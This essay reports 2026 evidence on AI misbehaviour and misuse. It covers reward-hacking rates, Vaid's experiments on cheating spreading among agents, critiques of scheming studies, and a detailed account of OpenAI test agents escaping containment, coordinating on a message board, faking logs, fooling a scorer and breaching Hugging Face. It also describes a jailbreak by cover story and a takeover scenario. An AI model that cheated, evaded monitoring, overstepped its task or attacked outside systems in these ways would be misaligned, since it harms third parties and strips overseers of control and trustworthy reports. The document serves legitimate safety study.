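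Later models still misbehave in other settings. In September 2026 AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than previous OpenAI models. These attacks tamper with software that other people will install. This is arguably more worrying than the blackmail, because the newer model misbehaved more often and was also much better at hacking.

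### How often models cheat on ordinary jobs

Millions of people ask AI systems to do routine work, far more than will ever ask one to decide whether to blackmail someone. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan published results from a test of reward hacking in routine work. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The company keeps the scenarios private so that developers cannot train their models on them.

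| Model | Developer | Runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that cheated when asked to free up space in file storage that several teams shared. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting it.

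These results give some support to Mueller's view that reward hacking is a fixable glitch. The worst model cheated nearly eighty times as often as the best, so modern AI systems evidently need not cheat frequently. AISI's work gives similar support. According to CyberScoop, AISI found that a model's tendency to cheat was unrelated to its capability, and its researchers suspect that developers' training methods are the cause.

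But a low rate is not zero, and people use these systems a great deal. If GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of real tasks, independently each time, the chance of at least one cheat in a hundred tasks would be

$$1 - 0.992^{100} \approx 0.55$$

or 55%. Most of these cheats would do little harm. The harm from each one depends on what the agent can reach, though, so a constant rate of cheating becomes more dangerous as agents get more ability and access.

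The headline of Cawley (2026), *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, expresses a common worry that such a model would also cheat when the stakes are higher. It might, but a score on one kind of test does not reliably predict behaviour on another. For example, OpenAI's models have the lowest rates in Gray Swan's table but did much worse in an experiment that included other agents.

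### Cheating that spreads

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents from six leading models. Vaid registered the plans in advance, which makes it harder to pick out a flattering result afterwards. Each agent had to write a program that passed a set of tests, but one test was faulty and correct code failed it. The agent could act honestly by submitting correct code anyway or reporting the fault, or it could cheat by writing code designed to pass the faulty test, which the instructions forbade.

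In the tests, 7% of agents working alone cheated. In teams that shared a record of everyone's work, 33% cheated in the first round, before the record contained anything to copy. Vaid traced the difference to one sentence in the teams' instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. With that sentence in their instructions, 30 of 68 agents working alone cheated, while 4 of 68 agents in teams cheated after Vaid removed it.

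Seeing another agent's cheat accepted had a much larger effect. Of the agents who found a teammate's cheat marked "accepted" in the record, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Labelling the cheat as rejected helped, but many agents still cheated. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat in the record cheated themselves.

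Vaid also built networks of 256 agents in which each agent could see the work of six neighbours, and planted one cheating agent in each network. None of the work carried an "accepted" label. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Warnings from honest agents slowed the spread. In a smaller experiment, one planted cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat, but only 12 cheated after one warning and 2 after two warnings.

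Vaid offers two explanations for the copying. The "accepted" label may act as permission, which would explain why changing only the label changed behaviour so much. Or the record may provide a method that works, which would explain why so many agents copied cheats that the reviewer had rejected. Both could be true, and neither involves a plan to deceive anyone.

The models differed here too. Claude Opus 5.5 followed the rule every time, and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Every OpenAI model in the study became more likely to cheat after seeing one. In another study that Vaid cites, the older Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did. So neither Gray Swan's table nor Vaid's results show which company makes the most trustworthy AI overall.

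Karnofsky's argument about large populations of AI systems assumes that they all pursue the same goal. Vaid's agents did not agree on a goal, but the same bad behaviour still spread from one to another. However, that behaviour was a shortcut in a programming exercise, and taking the same shortcut is very different from acting together against people.

### Lessons from a chimp

*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) makes serious criticisms of many behaviour tests. It reviews claims that AI systems "scheme", meaning that they covertly and strategically pursue aims that people did not intend, and compares this research with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. The reviewers work at AISI, which runs such tests itself.

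A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs. When she first saw a swan, she signed "water bird", which people took as evidence that she could combine words creatively. But researchers were collecting impressive anecdotes without knowing how often such combinations would turn up by chance. The psychologist Herb Terrace, who had hoped to prove that his own chimpanzee, Nim, could use language, eventually recorded and counted everything. He found that the trainers had been prompting Nim without realising it, and that Nim's longest "sentence", at 16 signs, was a plea for an orange.

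Summerfield and colleagues see similar mistakes in research on scheming. They discuss a story from OpenAI's report on GPT-4, in which the model hired a worker through the website TaskRabbit and pretended to be blind so that the worker would solve a puzzle for it. People who repeat the story seldom mention that a researcher suggested TaskRabbit and did the browsing.

They also criticise studies that have no suitable comparison. They accept that OpenAI's o3 was cheating in one chess study when it tried to rewrite the position of the pieces in 74% of games. But the study also counted unexpected moves as hacks, on the grounds that the AI might be trying to confuse its opponent, though it might just have been playing badly.

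The objection about contrived scenarios applies directly to the blackmail experiment. Anthropic acknowledges in the supplementary material that it closed off other ways for the model to reach its goal and put the model under strong pressure. The experiment therefore shows that models can produce blackmail, but gives little idea of how often they would do so in a real office. Office workers rarely learn at the same time that their boss is about to dismiss them and that he has a secret they could use to stop him.

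Ambiguous instructions are a separate problem. Researchers have reported that models sometimes resist shutdown or avoid monitoring, but in some of these experiments the model had conflicting instructions. Summerfield and colleagues suggest testing the same conflict with a harmless story. Suppose someone tells a model to recommend one dessert and also tells it that another is better. If it wavers, nobody would consider that a threat to humanity, but the cause might be the same as in the shutdown and monitoring experiments.

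Language models can role-play almost any character. Summerfield and colleagues compare them to an actor, whose performance as a gangster does not show any desire to hurt people. They therefore object to language that attributes intentions to the models too readily. For instance, *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* quotes Anthropic's statement that the harmful behaviours in its experiments "emerged not from confusion or error, but from deliberate strategic reasoning".

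Summerfield and colleagues want better experiments because they take the danger of scheming seriously. They do not say that scheming is impossible, or even unlikely in future systems.

### Replies and better experiments

One deception study, in which a model traded on inside information and then hid it from its manager, presented its result as an existence proof and did not try to estimate how often such deception would happen. One clear example is enough to refute the claim that an AI system would never deceive its user without being told to, however strange the circumstances. Showing that the behaviour is common takes much better evidence.

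The actor comparison is also less reassuring than it sounds, because an actor playing a gangster has a rubber knife, while an AI system playing a character may have access to a company's real email. Its threats would then reach a real person, whether or not it meant them. Role-play does matter for predicting when a system will do harm. A system that does harm only when the situation resembles a thriller should be much safer in ordinary work than one with an aim of its own.

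Anthropic tried to test whether Claude Opus 4 was merely playing along with a story it had recognised by looking at what the model wrote before acting. The model chose blackmail in 55.1% of runs when it wrote that the situation was real, but in only 6.5% when it wrote that it was probably in a test. We should expect the opposite if it was merely playing along. But Anthropic did not assign those beliefs at random, and a model's written reasoning can leave out the real causes of its behaviour, so the result is suggestive at best.

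*Personal Statement on AI Risk* warns that good behaviour in a test is becoming weaker evidence. An AISI test gives this warning some support, because it showed that agents can find out a surprising amount about their surroundings. When AISI put an agent called OpenClaw in an isolated test environment, the agent worked out the institute's name, inferred who one of the human operators was, and pieced together a timeline of some of the institute's research.

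The objection about ambiguous instructions is easier to test, since researchers can make the instructions clear, as Kouremetis did. One version told the models to solve the exercises legitimately and not to search the internet for solutions. A stricter version listed forbidden behaviour and warned that cheating would mean automatic failure. Cheating fell from 33.0% to 8.5%, a drop of roughly three quarters, which suggests that critics were right about a large part of the problem. But eight models still passed some exercises by cheating under the strictest version, and in four models the instructions sometimes made cheating more common.

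Vaid's experiments answer several of the complaints in *Lessons from a Chimp*. They have comparison groups and large samples, and the instructions always forbade the cheat. They are still somewhat contrived, because the faulty test could not be passed honestly and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. But reporting the fault was still a sensible option for an honest agent.

The best-controlled experiments are about cheating on programming exercises. The experiments about blackmail and seizing advantages are much closer to what people fear, but their evidence is much weaker, which should bother people on both sides of the debate.

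Cases outside the laboratory help answer the complaint that the test scenarios are artificial. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a collection by the AI evaluation organisation METR, lists 44 incidents in which agents took steps clearly against their users' intentions. In 25 of them, the agent both overstepped its task and engaged in some form of deception. The collection shows that this behaviour occurs without a researcher inventing a story to provoke it, but it can't show how often, because nobody knows how many tasks passed without incident.

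AISI disclosed that during one of its routine hacking tests in 2026, agents took sustained action against real people and organisations without permission. Stokel-Walker reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* that models from Anthropic and OpenAI were involved. AISI later investigated why one of them, Anthropic's Mythos 5, had pursued an unsanctioned supply-chain attack. OpenAI's agents had also left a test environment when they broke into Hugging Face in July 2026.

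### Lasting aims and survival outside the developer's systems

A system that can break into a hardened company network for $168 has one of the abilities that taking control would require. Step 2 is therefore defensible only if it means that today's AI lacks *enough* of these abilities to take control and keep it. That version of the claim is much harder to refute.

One missing requirement for a takeover is an aim that outlasts the assigned job, or at least one that many separate runs of a system share. Agents that cheat are usually trying to finish a job that somebody gave them. In Vaid's experiments, the habit of cheating mostly ended with the conversation. There, 70% of agents that had seen a cheat accepted went on to cheat again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of agents that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent continued with only the first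 agent's notes, the figure fell to 39%. In the networks of 256 agents, where no work carried an "accepted" label, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second problem.

That is mildly reassuring about what agents pick up from one another, but less so about what developers might put into a model by mistake. Every copy of a model has the same weights, so a tendency that arose in training would persist across conversations without notes or memories. Vaid cites several studies in which reward hacking learned in training spread to unrelated tasks. If training produced an aim that appeared only in rare circumstances, 25 scenarios might easily miss it.

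The tests also don't show whether a system could survive a determined attempt to switch it off. To survive, it would have to do all four of RepliBench's jobs in sequence while people searched for it. RepliBench tests parts of those jobs one at a time, and Zero Energy tests a break-in with nobody trying to stop it. Neither tests the whole sequence against people who know what is happening and control the power supply.

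A realistic test of the whole sequence would require releasing a capable system onto computers its testers did not control, and no responsible laboratory would do that. AISI has tightened the security of its test environment since its agents escaped and acted against real people, and it says more work remains. For now, direct evidence about survival will come mainly from simulations and accidents.

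## The breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts more than a million AI models and datasets. Nobody had told them to. According to Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*, this was the first publicly known case of AI agents planning and carrying out such an attack by themselves.

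### The test and the early warnings

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks. Each task gives an agent software with a known flaw, which it has to use to retrieve a hidden string of characters called a flag. OpenAI wanted to measure the most its models could do, so it switched off safeguards that normally stop them from hacking.

Most of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents, and that it never intended to release. The rest, about 5%, ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released to the public on 9 July, while the attack was under way.

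There had been signs of trouble for two months. On 8 May, during training, an agent tried to get onto the internet after OpenAI unintentionally gave it an impossible spreadsheet task, which depended on files it couldn't reach. Four days later another agent, stuck on a similar task, left a note asking other agents for a missing file. By the end of May agents were leaving one another messages and had reached the internet, and a team at OpenAI had noticed some of this.

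On 27 June a security tool raised an alert, which staff traced to agents using an improvised message board during an ExploitGym test. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the staff on call decided they did not need to stop the test. On 4 July the agents' activity crashed an internal service. OpenAI repaired the service, unintentionally erasing the message board, and resumed the tests on 7 July. The people leading the repair had not realized that the agents were talking to one another.

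### The attack

OpenAI then launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. On 8 July some of them set up a new message board. They got out of the test environment through previously unknown flaws in a service OpenAI provided for installing software. On 10 July an agent found working login details for Hugging Face accounts on the public internet and shared them with the others. Agents entered Hugging Face's production systems on 11 July, and the company shut them out on 13 July.

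Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, adds up the daily totals that Hugging Face published and gets 17,613 recovered actions over about four and a half days, or nearly three a minute. Most of them failed, according to Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*. A Hugging Face employee told Forlini that the agents ran destructive commands to the company's cloud systems only as simulations.

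The agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, downloaded four private collections of code and took a limited amount of private data. In its *Security incident disclosure* of 16 July, Hugging Face said it had found no evidence of tampering with the public models and datasets that its users download. Dubach adds that the agents had permission to change some of the company's code, so a lack of access does not explain this.

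Nobody has fully explained why the attack faded. At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large share of the agents, including the most important coordinators, stopped at the same time. Outside investigators think some external process probably killed them, but don't know what it was. Activity had already fallen substantially when Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents the next day.

### How OpenAI found out

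Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI got in touch the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. Meanwhile, some agents had turned to OpenAI's internal systems. On 19 July OpenAI's security monitoring flagged unusual use of login credentials there, and the same day agents gained full control of a cluster of research computers. On 20 July OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face login details among files the agents had stored, and Hugging Face recognised two of them from its own investigation.

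OpenAI took eleven days from the start of the attack, and four days from Hugging Face's public announcement, to connect its agents to the break-in. It told the public on 21 July. By 23 July it had shut down the family of models responsible, apart from one little-used version that it found and stopped on 29 July.

These dates bear on the argument that people can always switch an AI off. OpenAI owned the computers and paid for the electricity throughout, so it could have stopped the agents at any time. It didn't because the people able to do so hadn't understood what the agents were doing.

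### The causes OpenAI names

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) names four kinds of misaligned behaviour that contributed to the breach, including reward hacking. In a training run that helped to produce the research model, agents increasingly searched for hidden files and probed the systems around them, and the training then reinforced this behaviour. OpenAI thinks this reinforcement may have made the finished model more likely to do the same in the hacking tests.

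Another is persistence on tasks that looked impossible. None of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed on the message board. The rate for each unsolved task, compared with the rate for each of the other 700, was

$$\frac{0.93/198}{0.07/700} \approx 47$$

so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up. Some of that is unsurprising, because an agent that can do its task has little reason to ask for help. But many of these tasks probably had no legitimate solution at all. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30 to 40 percent of its target programs are impossible to break into in the intended way, and OpenAI concedes that its agents rarely gave up.

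OpenAI also names unauthorised communication between agents. It trains some agents to work in teams, and believes that other agents carried the habit over to tests in which they were supposed to work alone. The message board let them pool their discoveries and continue where others had left off.

Finally, agents adopted goals from one another. One agent wrote in its reasoning that it should not harm real infrastructure, and paused. Another agent then posted permission to go ahead, with a six-minute deadline. The first agent treated this as authorisation and carried on, although no human had authorised anything.

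The attack gained the agents no marks. Most of them already had the correct flag, which they had worked out by cheating. They had also read the research paper about ExploitGym and inferred that the scoring program would check how they had got the flag. OpenAI's version made no such check, so they could have submitted their answers days earlier and passed.

OpenAI argues that its ordinary safeguards would have made a great difference. In a test it designed after the incident, models were over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure when run with ChatGPT's instructions and software. OpenAI also says that its current monitoring of agents' reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face. That is plausible, but OpenAI refined this monitoring during the investigation, when it already knew what to look for. An alert also helps only if somebody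 acts on it, and in June the staff who received one let the test continue.

### What the outside investigators found

OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to control AI systems, to examine the agents' behaviour. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI. They studied more than 70,000 messages and files from the message board, along with about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents used the board and about 700 of them joined the attack.

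The investigators' account differs from OpenAI's mainly on motive. OpenAI says a primary driver of the incident was agents looking up solutions online. The investigators found that the agents mostly wanted to learn how the scoring program worked so that they could fool it. The agents had little need for an answer key because they had developed a universal cheat within four hours, as Greenblatt (2026) notes in *Brief independent investigation*. In a sample of 100 agents that joined when the attack was growing fastest, about 60 mainly wanted to understand the scorer, and about 30 mainly wanted to find solutions or other agents' work. METR warns that the two motives overlap and that it had no time to check these classifications in detail, so the disagreement with OpenAI may be mostly one of emphasis.

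The emphasis is important, though, because stealing an answer key helps an agent pass one test, while studying how to deceive the examiner could also help it later. Some agents learned to fake parts of the record of their own actions, and about 7% of the transcripts contain such fakes. The ones that the investigators found were small, obvious experiments. The agents' reasoning was almost always about deceiving the automated scorer rather than people, but people would have read the same records.

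The two accounts also give different impressions of the agents' scruples. OpenAI quotes several agents that called the attack unethical and left, but METR found that such concerns rarely changed what agents did. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% took part. One agent acknowledged that the attack was outside its task, then reasoned: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Across all the transcripts, the investigators found three to six agents that considered telling a human, but none that tried.

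Many agents helped others to their own detriment. Some ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own chance of passing, because the results would be useful to the group, and other agents pressured the reluctant ones. OpenAI had trained the model to collaborate, which may help explain this behaviour, but it still shows that an agent can drift far from its assigned task.

Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI limited the dates the investigators could examine. They concentrated on 7 to 13 July and did not assess the missed warnings, the training, or the later attack on OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI could also remove confidential details from their report, though the investigators say it removed nothing else important to their conclusions. They had far too much text to read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, which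 had taken part in the attack, to analyse it. They noticed that it tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it read about, and they could not rule out that it had misled them.

### Did the agents do what OpenAI asked?

The agents were taking a hacking test when they breached Hugging Face. Alan Woodward, a professor of cybersecurity, denied that they had gone rogue. "It was asked to do something, and it did it," he told Stokel-Walker (2026) in *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack*.

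Woodward spoke the day after OpenAI's announcement, and METR's later findings are evidence against his view. Each agent was told to use one particular flaw in one particular program, and that it would fail if it used another method. Agents wrote that Hugging Face was outside their task, and some also worked for hours on projects that could not help them complete it. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, gave a better description. He said that "rogue" is accurate if it means behaviour far outside what OpenAI intended, but not if it means that the model had developed malicious goals.

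The blogger Scott Alexander gives a different reply in Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident*. He argues that even if the AI was only doing what it was told, misalignment was always going to work that way. His example is the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI told to make as many paperclips as possible. It follows this instruction perfectly by turning the whole world into paperclips, which kills everyone.

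In *Going rogue*, the mathematician Olle Häggström makes the same comparison in reply to Oli Buckley, another cybersecurity professor, who had said the models didn't develop an agenda of their own. Häggström doesn't dispute Buckley's facts, but he objects to the reassurance people take from them, because if a paperclip maximiser wouldn't count as rogue either, then "it didn't go rogue" is no reason to relax.

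Häggström and Alexander are right that an AI doesn't need a sinister goal to be dangerous. But comparing these agents to a paperclip maximiser is less helpful for judging how dangerous they were. A paperclip maximiser has a task that never ends, and it would fight anyone who tried to switch it off. The agents had a test to pass on a limited budget, and some handed their notes to a successor as their budgets ran down. When Hugging Face cancelled their login details, one of them concluded that the service was probably overloaded and decided to wait.

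### Negligence, accident or warning

Klonick (2026), in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out*, an article for the legal publication Lawfare, blames OpenAI for the breach and writes that the models escaped "because someone left the door open". She argues that OpenAI disabled its own safeguards, botched its containment and exposed another business to harm, then issued an apology that also advertised how powerful its models are.

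The reports that came out a month later support much of this. OpenAI ran its most dangerous tests without the monitoring it used elsewhere, and carried on after several warnings. The agents weren't especially stealthy. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *More On An Internal OpenAI Model Hacking Into HuggingFace* that "OpenAI just didn't look." But the agents got out through flaws that the software's own maker hadn't known about, so "left the door open" understates what they did. The evidence for their abilities also no longer comes from OpenAI alone.

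Klonick's account explains why nobody stopped the agents, but not why they attacked. If a zoo leaves a cage unlocked and a tiger mauls a visitor, the zoo is negligent, but the tiger is still dangerous. The incident is a mixed case because people trained a model to be relentless, gave it impossible tasks and failed to watch it, and the model then did things none of them wanted. It wasn't misuse, because nobody intended the harm.

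Some people went further than Klonick and suggested that OpenAI had staged the breach for publicity. Klonick explicitly rejects that idea, and Häggström worries about the people who hold it. He writes that they are so sure AI agents cannot act outside their users' intentions that when it happens, they assume everyone is lying.

The Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026) takes a calmer view. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in 1984 that very complex systems will sometimes fail in ways that even perfect management could not prevent, which he called normal accidents. The article mainly compares the breach to the Morris worm of 1988, a graduate student's experiment that got out of hand and infected about 6,000 computers, roughly a tenth of the internet. Nobody had meant any harm, and the shock led to the first computer emergency response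 team. On this reading, an accident is valuable if it does little damage and people can understand its causes.

I would not call this one normal in Perrow's sense, as better management could have prevented it.

OpenAI had two months of warnings. The comparison with 1988 is more useful for showing how long learning takes. The response team created that year began with four part-time workers, and building a working international network around it took until about 2005. According to the article, we probably don't have that long this time.

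OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot", meaning evidence that capable agents can now get around technical controls and take dangerous actions that no human directed. It paused some of its training, and in late August its largest planned training run was still on hold. Sceptics can fairly take this as a sign that people react when something goes wrong, but OpenAI reacted only after the agents had attacked another company.

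### How close the agents came to taking control

Alexander's post mentions that Samuel Hammond, an economist who writes about AI policy, distinguishes an AI that merely misbehaves from a true rogue AI, which has escaped its servers and is acting to evade human control. By that standard, the July incident was misbehaviour.

The agents reached other people's computers, but the model's weights never left OpenAI's. The Foundation for American Innovation's *On the Loose* (2026) describes the agents as an early example of AI going rogue, but stresses that somebody could have found the machines that held the weights and unplugged them if all else had failed. The agents often tried to get past automated security checks, but the investigators found only rare and weak signs that the agents were trying to hide from people.

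| Part of a means of taking control | In the July incident |
|---|---|
| Breaking into real, defended systems | Present |
| Acting for days without human approval | Present |
| Cooperation among many agents | Present, but clumsy: agents disrupted one another's work and ignored requests to pause |
| Work that outlasts a single agent | Present: agents left notes, tools and login details for others |
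| Hiding from people | Barely present |
| A shared aim | Present, but limited to beating the test |
| Running on computers outside the developer's control | Absent for the model itself, though agents ran programs on outside machines |
| Resisting shutdown | No sign of it |
| Control of weapons, robots or power supplies | Absent |

Several of these had looked doubtful on laboratory evidence alone. Karnofsky's argument about large populations of AI systems depends on them sharing a goal, and in this breach hundreds of agents with different tasks settled on one that no human had assigned. Access also outlasted the agents that had gained it. On 19 July, agents running on a different unreleased model found keys that earlier agents had left behind and used them to regain administrator access to a service that OpenAI had been trying to secure.

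In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, writes in a personal capacity that compared with the reward hacks of six months earlier, the incident feels "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". Those hacks typically involved a single agent editing a test or opening an answer file. She expects that within six months, by the end of February 2027, agents will probably be *able* to set up a hidden, lasting operation inside an AI company. They could then recruit newer models, weaken the monitoring and gradually gain control of the company's research. By that time, governments and armies might depend on the company's systems.

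Her "50%" is an impression, and no scale exists to check it against. But her scenario exposes a weakness in Hammond's test. Agents that controlled the company would not need to escape from its servers, because the company would keep paying for their computers and electricity. Her scenario also starts with agents that are somewhat more capable, more patient and more inclined to deceive people than the ones in July, rather than with a radical scientific breakthrough.

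The later steps are much harder to believe. They require people to miss the problem for months while handing over more and more work. In July, Hugging Face shut the agents out within about two and a half days after they entered its systems. A hidden operation that attacked nobody would have no victim to raise the alarm, which supports Cotra's view. However, OpenAI detected the agents through its own monitoring on 19 July, though only after they had been attacking its internal systems for days.

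In Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident*, Alexander objects to the word "magic", which sceptics sometimes use for the remaining steps to AI taking control. He remembers people saying that AI would become dangerous only if someone could "magically" get billions of dollars' worth of computing power, which companies later got by ordinary means. His example is a good reason to ask sceptics exactly which step they think is impossible, but it isn't evidence that every remaining step is possible.

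### Other incidents in 2026

The breach was one of several incidents. The Institute for Law and AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* describes two others that came to light later. In May, OpenAI agents flooded RubyGems, a public library of software for programmers, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' login details. In June, an Australian government health portal was breached. According to Häggström, Anthropic has admitted to three incidents of its own in which a model under test reached the internet and hacked an outside party, the earliest in April. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* mentions dozens more cases of agents misbehaving at all the major AI companies.

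None of the other incidents is known to have approached the July attack in scale, but the public list includes only what somebody noticed and disclosed. OpenAI told European regulators about Hugging Face, but LawAI reports that it did not tell them about RubyGems. According to OpenAI's own report, its agents had used other people's exposed Hugging Face logins in May, two months before the attack.

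The incident is also evidence about misuse. Dean Ball, an OpenAI vice-president quoted by the Foundation for American Innovation, worries more about malicious people deploying swarms of agents on purpose. The July agents had to improvise a way to communicate, wasted days on a check that didn't exist, and got in one another's way. A criminal could give agents a proper communication system and a clear target.

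## Records and trials of human misuse

Step 4 of the sceptics' argument, that people can already do great harm with AI, is easy to check because AI companies publish accounts of the abusers they catch. Step 5 requires misuse that could permanently ruin humanity's prospects, and no known case comes close to that. The best evidence on whether such misuse could happen comes from trials that measure how much AI helps people with the work involved in making a virus.

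### Espionage and theft

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025) describes hackers who used the company's programming tool, Claude Code, in September 2025 to try to break into about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Some of the break-ins succeeded, according to The Hacker News' *Automated Cyber Espionage Campaign* (2025), and Anthropic banned the hackers' accounts.

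*Anthropic Disrupts First Documented Case of Large-Scale AI-Orchestrated Cyberattack*, a summary by the law firm Paul, Weiss, says that Anthropic blamed a Chinese state-sponsored group for the attack. The group got past Claude's safeguards by convincing the model that it was helping a cybersecurity firm test defences. Claude then carried out 80 to 90% of the operation by itself.

This was misuse in the strict sense, because people chose the victims and wanted the harm. But it weakens one defence of the sceptics' position, that a malicious person supplies most of what AI lacks, because the hackers supplied the aim and a cover story, and AI did most of the rest.

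Ten months later, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reported that every class of attacker it investigated had adopted this way of working. It describes a Russian espionage group that targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. The group stole more than 300,000 national identity records from a government authority in North Africa. When security software detected the group's malware, AI agents rewrote it until it was no longer detected. The human hackers stepped in mainly to adjust the agents' instructions.

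Criminals did much the same for money. Suspected members of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment, broke into one software company and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. In another theft, they used AI agents to do nearly all the work of collecting login credentials from more than 40 companies over about 34 hours. They also broke into an energy company and claimed they could control the car chargers in its customers' homes. If true, this is the closest of these cases to physical harm, but extortionists have a reason to exaggerate.

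These are serious crimes, but they are far less serious than an existential catastrophe. The attackers wanted secrets or money, which would be worthless after such a catastrophe. However, the cases don't show the worst that AI-assisted hackers could do, because these hackers had to use weaker models. Anthropic found no hacking with its most capable models, Fable and Mythos, which have stronger safeguards.

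### Influence operations

In October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had banned accounts behind two propaganda campaigns. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, describes a Russian front organisation, the Social Research Center, which claimed to study the Indian diaspora in Latin America. Its main purpose was to damage Ukraine's reputation there. It hired local researchers who apparently did not know they were working for Russians, and much of what it published was their work rather than AI's. The operators used ChatGPT to create fake leaked documents. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) adds that they mostly used it to write reports for their bosses.

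The Iranian campaign published nearly 100 articles under the names of seven invented Western journalists, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026). OpenAI had found another Russian campaign in August. *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) says that its operators were promoting the International Burke Institute, which calls itself an "expert community" based in Israel.

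It is hard to tell how much these campaigns achieved. In their internal reports, the operatives claimed that news outlets had picked up their stories and that a member of the European Parliament had responded to one. People tend to exaggerate when reporting to their bosses, so OpenAI checked the claims. According to NPR, it found that false stories placed in established media seemed to reach more people than fake social media accounts did. That suggests the hard part was getting into trusted outlets rather than producing text, which AI makes easy. Propagandists planted stories in newspapers long before ChatGPT, and nobody has measured how much worse these campaigns would have done without it.

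### Novices in a laboratory

Engineered disease is the danger that RAND could not rule out as a cause of extinction, and Anthropic's 2026 misuse report covers attempts at research on it. According to an Associated Press story carried by WDBO, Anthropic said it had blocked research that could have led to biological weapons. That description doesn't establish how close anyone came to making one. Uplift trials are more informative because they compare people who have AI with similar people who have only the internet.

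Early trials found that AI gave people little help in planning biological attacks. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) describes an OpenAI trial in which GPT-4 helped the 100 participants only slightly, if at all, and a RAND trial in which AI made no significant difference to how workable people's attack plans were. Neither trial tested laboratory work.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues ran the largest public trial in a real laboratory, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly gave 77 of them access to the best AI models of mid-2025, with safety filters switched off. The other 76 had only the internet. Over eight weeks, the participants attempted tasks that together resemble the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence.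 They worked with a virus that doesn't cause disease.

Of the 77 people with AI, 4 (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of the two success rates was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, which is compatible with AI cutting the success rate to about a quarter or multiplying it by more than two and a half. With only nine successes, the trial could not have detected a moderate benefit.

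AI may have helped with parts of the work. For 21 of the 22 stages tracked, more people reached the stage in the AI group than in the other group. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI would make success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than the main result. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, and the AI group became less convinced during the study that AI was helping them.

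Novices gained much more from AI on tasks done entirely on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Novices with AI beat experts without it on three of the four sets of problems that experts had also tried. Almost 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

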